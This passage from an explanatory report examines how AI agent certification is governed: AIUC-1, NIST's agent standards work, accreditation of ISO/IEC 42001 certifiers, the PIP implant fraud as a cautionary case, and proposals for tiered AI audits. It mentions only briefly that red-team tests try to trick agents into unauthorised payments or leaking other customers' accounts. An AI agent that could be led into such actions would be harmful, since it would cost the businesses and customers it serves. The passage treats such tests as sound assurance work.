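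Even if a European committee took only four years to write a standard, AIUC could revise AIUC-1 16 times in that period. How much this matters depends on the requirement. A rule that a named person must approve changes to an AI system will not go out of date in four years, but a list of ways to trick an agent into making a payment might not last four months. A public committee could write the lasting requirements, such as a limit on what an agent may spend without approval, and let competing laboratories update the list of attacks. The laboratories would have considerable power over how hard the test was, so somebody would also have to compare their results.

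### NIST as a public rival

In 2025, NIST began a pilot project to get AI standards started faster. It collects ideas from the public, writes an early text called a "zero draft" and offers it to a standards body, which then follows its normal procedure. The project's first subjects included documentation of AI models and data, and methods for testing AI systems.

A zero draft could weaken one advantage of large companies. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the European work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the debate. If the committee begins with a public text instead, companies have to argue for each change. But NIST doesn't control the final version, and the standards body may charge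 people to read it.

In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which deals with the same products as AIUC-1. NIST wants to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and support research on agent security and identity. Identity means knowing which agent is acting and on whose authority. For example, if an agent asks a bank to refund a shop's customer, the bank needs to know whether the agent belongs to the shop and how much the shop lets it spend.

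The initiative does not give sellers a certificate to show customers, so it cannot yet replace AIUC-1. The same is true of NIST's older framework for managing AI risk, which CEPA notes has no official certification comparable to ISO/IEC 42001's. Companies can say they follow the framework, but a cautious buyer will want someone else to check.

NIST could still do more to limit AIUC's power than another private certificate would. American law gives no copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so any certifier could copy NIST's requirements and test against them. If buyers began to ask for agents tested against those requirements, sellers could choose among several laboratories, much as makers of electrical products could after 1988. AIUC might well be one of those laboratories, and its experience with agents would give it an early advantage.

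That would require NIST to write requirements specific enough for a laboratory to test. Otherwise each certifier would set its own pass mark, and buyers might stay with the best-known certifier. If NIST leaves the detailed work to industry-led bodies, those bodies will own the resulting standards, and their licences will determine how freely certifiers can use them.

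## Accreditation: who checks the certifier

ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates, as CEPA notes. Private firms do both, so even a standard written by a well-balanced committee is only as good as the firm that checks whether a company has met it. Accreditation is meant to show that this firm is competent and independent enough of its clients. ISO/IEC 42001 has an accreditation system, in which outside authorities check the certifiers, but AIUC-1 does not.

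### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

When UiPath shows a customer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the customer is relying on several organisations it has probably never dealt with.

| Organisation | What it does | Main document it must follow |
|---|---|---|
| UiPath | Runs a system of policies, responsibilities and records for managing its AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Schellman | Audits that system and issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
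| ANAB | Accredits Schellman | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| Other accreditation bodies | Assess ANAB | An international agreement based on ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of every kind of management system, including those for quality and information security. In July, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems. SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, wrote it. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents for firms seeking accreditation, along with an ANAB rule.

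The international agreement predates AI certification. Accreditation bodies that sign it send assessors to examine one another. According to IAF (2019), the forum of accreditation bodies that set up the agreement, a certificate can "be recognized worldwide" if the certifier's accreditation body has signed. Members treat each other's certificates as equally reliable if the agreement covers only the general type of certification, such as product certification, and as equivalent if it also covers the particular standard.

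No higher authority checks the accreditation bodies, so the system ultimately depends on them to assess one another. Certifiers also pay fees to the bodies that accredit them, which repeats the issuer-pays problem one level up. The conflict is probably milder there, because an accreditation body has many certifiers as customers and losing one matters less. But a large certifier may hold several accreditations and could give up the strictest one.

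### What impartiality requires

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems. A certifier that has carried out internal audits of a company's system must wait at least two years before certifying it. Without these rules, a firm could charge a client to design its procedures and then charge again to certify them. Someone other than the auditor must also decide whether to grant the certificate.

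ISO/IEC added stricter rules for AI. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can tell a client that nobody is responsible for approving changes to a model, but it can't recommend a particular approval system. It may visit before the audit only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready. It may not do a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments", and it may not outsource the certification work.

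The same document sets minimum qualifications. An auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least a year with AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. The auditor must also have spent ten days on audits of management systems, or taken part in three such audits, within the past five years. A team leader normally needs experience of three AI management audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits will do instead, because few people have led AI audits yet. Some early certificates may therefore come from teams whose leader gained their audit experience in information security.

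Certifiers must also have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to the size of their clients. This covers the certifier's liability for its own failures, not losses from a client's faulty product. It gives injured parties someone to claim from, but the certifier's insurer, like AIUC's, pays most of the cost.

These rules apply only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the British accountants' body ICAEW, warned in ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes wrongly assume ISO/IEC 42006 covers all AI audits. A certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, services or processes. UiPath may advertise that it manages its AI under a certified system, but it may not put the mark on an agent as if Schellman had tested the agent.

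### The certifiers so far

ANAB accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, Schellman, in September 2024, according to Schellman (2024). That was nine months after the standard came out and ten months before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, the first international standard for AI auditors' skills.

Britain took longer. In November, BSI (2025) announced that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, the first certifier UKAS had accredited for that standard, and that it also had Dutch accreditation. CEPA dates the British decision to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. In March, BSI (2026) added accreditation from ANAB.

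BSI is Britain's national standards body, brought together the British experts who worked on ISO/IEC 42006, and sells certification. When the new rules appeared in July, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. It said hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and AI developers provided many of these services. The concern is reasonable, but stricter rules for auditors also benefit an established certifier that can easily meet them. UiPath had a similar conflict of interest when it advised on AIUC-1 before its own audit.

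BSI, by contrast, could not approve itself. UKAS says it assessed BSI's technical ability and management system during and after a pilot project. UKAS also let in competitors, listing seven certifiers in the pilot's first group, including Schellman, Intertek and LRQA, with another 12 applications under way. One of the seven, ISOQAR, had its accreditation by March, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). British companies can therefore already choose between accredited certifiers.

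### Sensiba's audit, with AIUC watching

Sensiba has been through both systems. In May 2025, ANAB accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 after examining, according to Sensiba, its certification policies and procedures and how it carried them out. For AIUC-1, AIUC assessed the firm on its audit of Cresta. Sensiba explained that it had provisional permission while this "witness audit" was under way and would receive full permission once it completed the audit to AIUC's satisfaction, which it did by November.

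Watching an auditor at work is good practice. A firm can promise thorough interviews in its manual, but an observer can see whether the auditor accepts the first answer. UKAS sent assessors to watch ISO/IEC 42001 audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. AIUC probably knows better than any accreditation body what a good AIUC-1 audit looks like.

In the Cresta audit, AIUC tested the agent, judged the auditor and made the final decision on the certificate. If Sensiba, the auditor, had noticed that AIUC's prompts never tried to make the agent reveal another customer's account, it would have had to criticise AIUC's tests while AIUC was deciding whether to approve it as an auditor. Sensiba may well have been willing to do so, but an auditor that hoped for an easy approval would have kept quiet.

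If ANAB had done the watching, Sensiba could have raised the problem with someone who had no stake in AIUC-1. The larger gain would have come from ANAB's examining AIUC as well, because AIUC issues the certificate. An AI agent is a product, so the relevant document would probably have been ISO/IEC 17065, which covers certifiers of products, processes and services. An assessor would have asked:

- whether the people who decide on certificates are different from those who run the tests;
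- whether AIUC's commission on insurance gives it a reason to pass weak agents;
- how AIUC chooses its attack scenarios and knows that they work; and
- who hears a complaint from a company that fails.

An assessor could also look at the secret scenarios in confidence, so someone outside AIUC could judge them without applicants learning the exact attacks.

Accreditation wouldn't necessarily require AIUC to split up. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a scheme's owner to also be its certifier, as long as it controls the conflicts of interest this creates. AIUC could probably continue to write the requirements, run the tests and issue the certificates. It might need to change the gap assessment it gives applicants if that includes advice on how to fix the gaps, and it would need to explain convincingly how it controls any conflict of interest from the insurance.

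AIUC's partnership with the AICPA, which Bramwell reported in October, could provide some outside checking. Other accountants already review the accounting firms that do SOC 2 work, and those reviews could extend to the combined report. But a reviewer could confirm that an accountant had gathered enough evidence without checking AIUC's tests.

Outside accreditation also takes time. UKAS announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation about two years after the standard appeared, whereas AIUC had its first outside auditor about seven months after launching AIUC-1. If an accreditation body had to approve each quarterly revision, it would either delay new tests or approve them with little scrutiny. It would do better to assess AIUC's procedure for updating the tests and then check a sample of the updates.

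### Approved certification and the PIP breast implants

Accreditation can show that a certifier follows the rules, but the rules may be too weak. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared, and women in dozens of countries received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that the authorities had approved for such work, had certified PIP's quality system.

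TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's staff hid evidence of its fraud before the inspectors arrived. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a product might break the rules. The Court added that the certifier's job was to protect patients, but left compensation to national law.

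Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. But in 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the certifier had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was also a victim of PIP's fraud.

The French rulings suggest that TÜV Rheinland should have done more. But the European ruling is more troubling for anyone relying on accreditation, because it means a certifier could usually meet its legal duties without opening an implant or arriving unannounced. An accreditation body checking whether TÜV Rheinland had followed those rules might have found nothing wrong. The EU has since changed the rules, and medical device certifiers must now make surprise visits at least once every five years.

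An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has a similar weakness. Before the audit begins, the certifier must ask whether the client is withholding relevant information, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential. If the certifier can't do a proper audit without that information, it must refuse to go ahead. This works well with an honest client that worries about trade secrets, but a client like PIP would say it was withholding nothing.

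Accreditation bodies face the same problem when they watch certifiers. Suppose a certifier does careless work in one audit out of ten. An assessor who watches three audits picked at random has a 73% chance of seeing only good ones, even if the auditors behave no better than usual while someone is watching:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

They probably will behave better. The random rechecks in the Gujarat experiment avoided this, because the engineers repeated the auditors' measurements without warning.

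An accreditation body sometimes examines the standard as well as the certifier. UKAS's *Accredited Certification of Competence Management Systems*, which covers certificates for how organisations manage their workers' skills, requires a certifier using somebody else's scheme to make sure the scheme is complete and sound. UKAS then reviews the scheme as part of the accreditation. This review might catch a missing appeals procedure or a requirement too vague to audit. It is less likely to settle whether an AI agent that resists 97% of attacks is safe enough, which depends partly on how much risk the public should accept.

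### How much an auditor gets to see

An accredited auditor can't report on something the client never shows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of the companies that develop the most capable AI models relied on public information and products that anyone could use. When a developer gave an assessor more access, it usually did so under a private contract whose terms outsiders rarely saw. The developer could influence when the assessment happened, what it covered and what the assessor published.

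Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This was the best that AI auditors achieved at the time. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the whole company. At the third, the auditor relies on the company's word even less. At the fourth, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to change the result. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible, and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

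In the PIP case, an audit that relied on the company's own account could miss the industrial silicone, however competent the auditor, but a fourth-level audit would have to find it. The levels could also make certificates more informative, because a buyer comparing two accredited auditors would know if one had taken the developer's word about its safety tests and the other had repeated them.

Even at a higher level, an audit's results can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. AIUC-1's quarterly retests partly address this, but a company that replaced its agent's model the day after a retest could go nearly three months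 before the next one.

They also want an accreditation programme for auditors of advanced AI, with different grades and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. It would be stronger than an ordinary accreditation body because an elected government would have approved the rules it enforced. But companies would have a strong reason to try to capture it, because it would be the only such body.

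Two of the paper's many co-authors, Rajiv Dattani and Cristian Trout, work for AIUC. The paper says its co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it, and its proposals concern the developers of advanced models rather than business agents. Still, Dattani co-founded AIUC, which authorises its own auditors, and he co-wrote a paper calling for outside accreditation. AIUC could apply the idea to AIUC-1 without waiting for a new law.

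### The powers that accreditation leaves

If AIUC sought accreditation for itself and its auditors, it would lose some control over checking but very little over the standard.

| Power | With outside accreditation |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an auditor is competent | Passes to the accreditation body |
| Refusing to let a competent auditor use the scheme | Stays with AIUC, unless it agrees to accept every accredited firm |
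| Judging whether its own tests are sound | AIUC has to justify them to an outside assessor |
| Deciding on a complaint from a rejected company | AIUC needs a fair procedure, with people who did not make the original decision |
| Changing the requirements | Stays with AIUC |
| Setting fees | Stays with AIUC |
| Controlling the text and the name | Stays with AIUC |

Accreditation therefore guards better against careless or biased certification than against monopoly. It could even strengthen a monopoly, because a cautious buyer or regulator would be more willing to require AIUC-1 if ANAB had accredited AIUC.

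AIUC would help competition much more if it also let any accredited certifier test agents and issue AIUC-1 certificates. The accreditation body could then check that a rival's attack scenarios were as demanding as AIUC's, much as OSHA checks laboratories that test to UL's standards. But AIUC could still charge those rivals for using its text and name.
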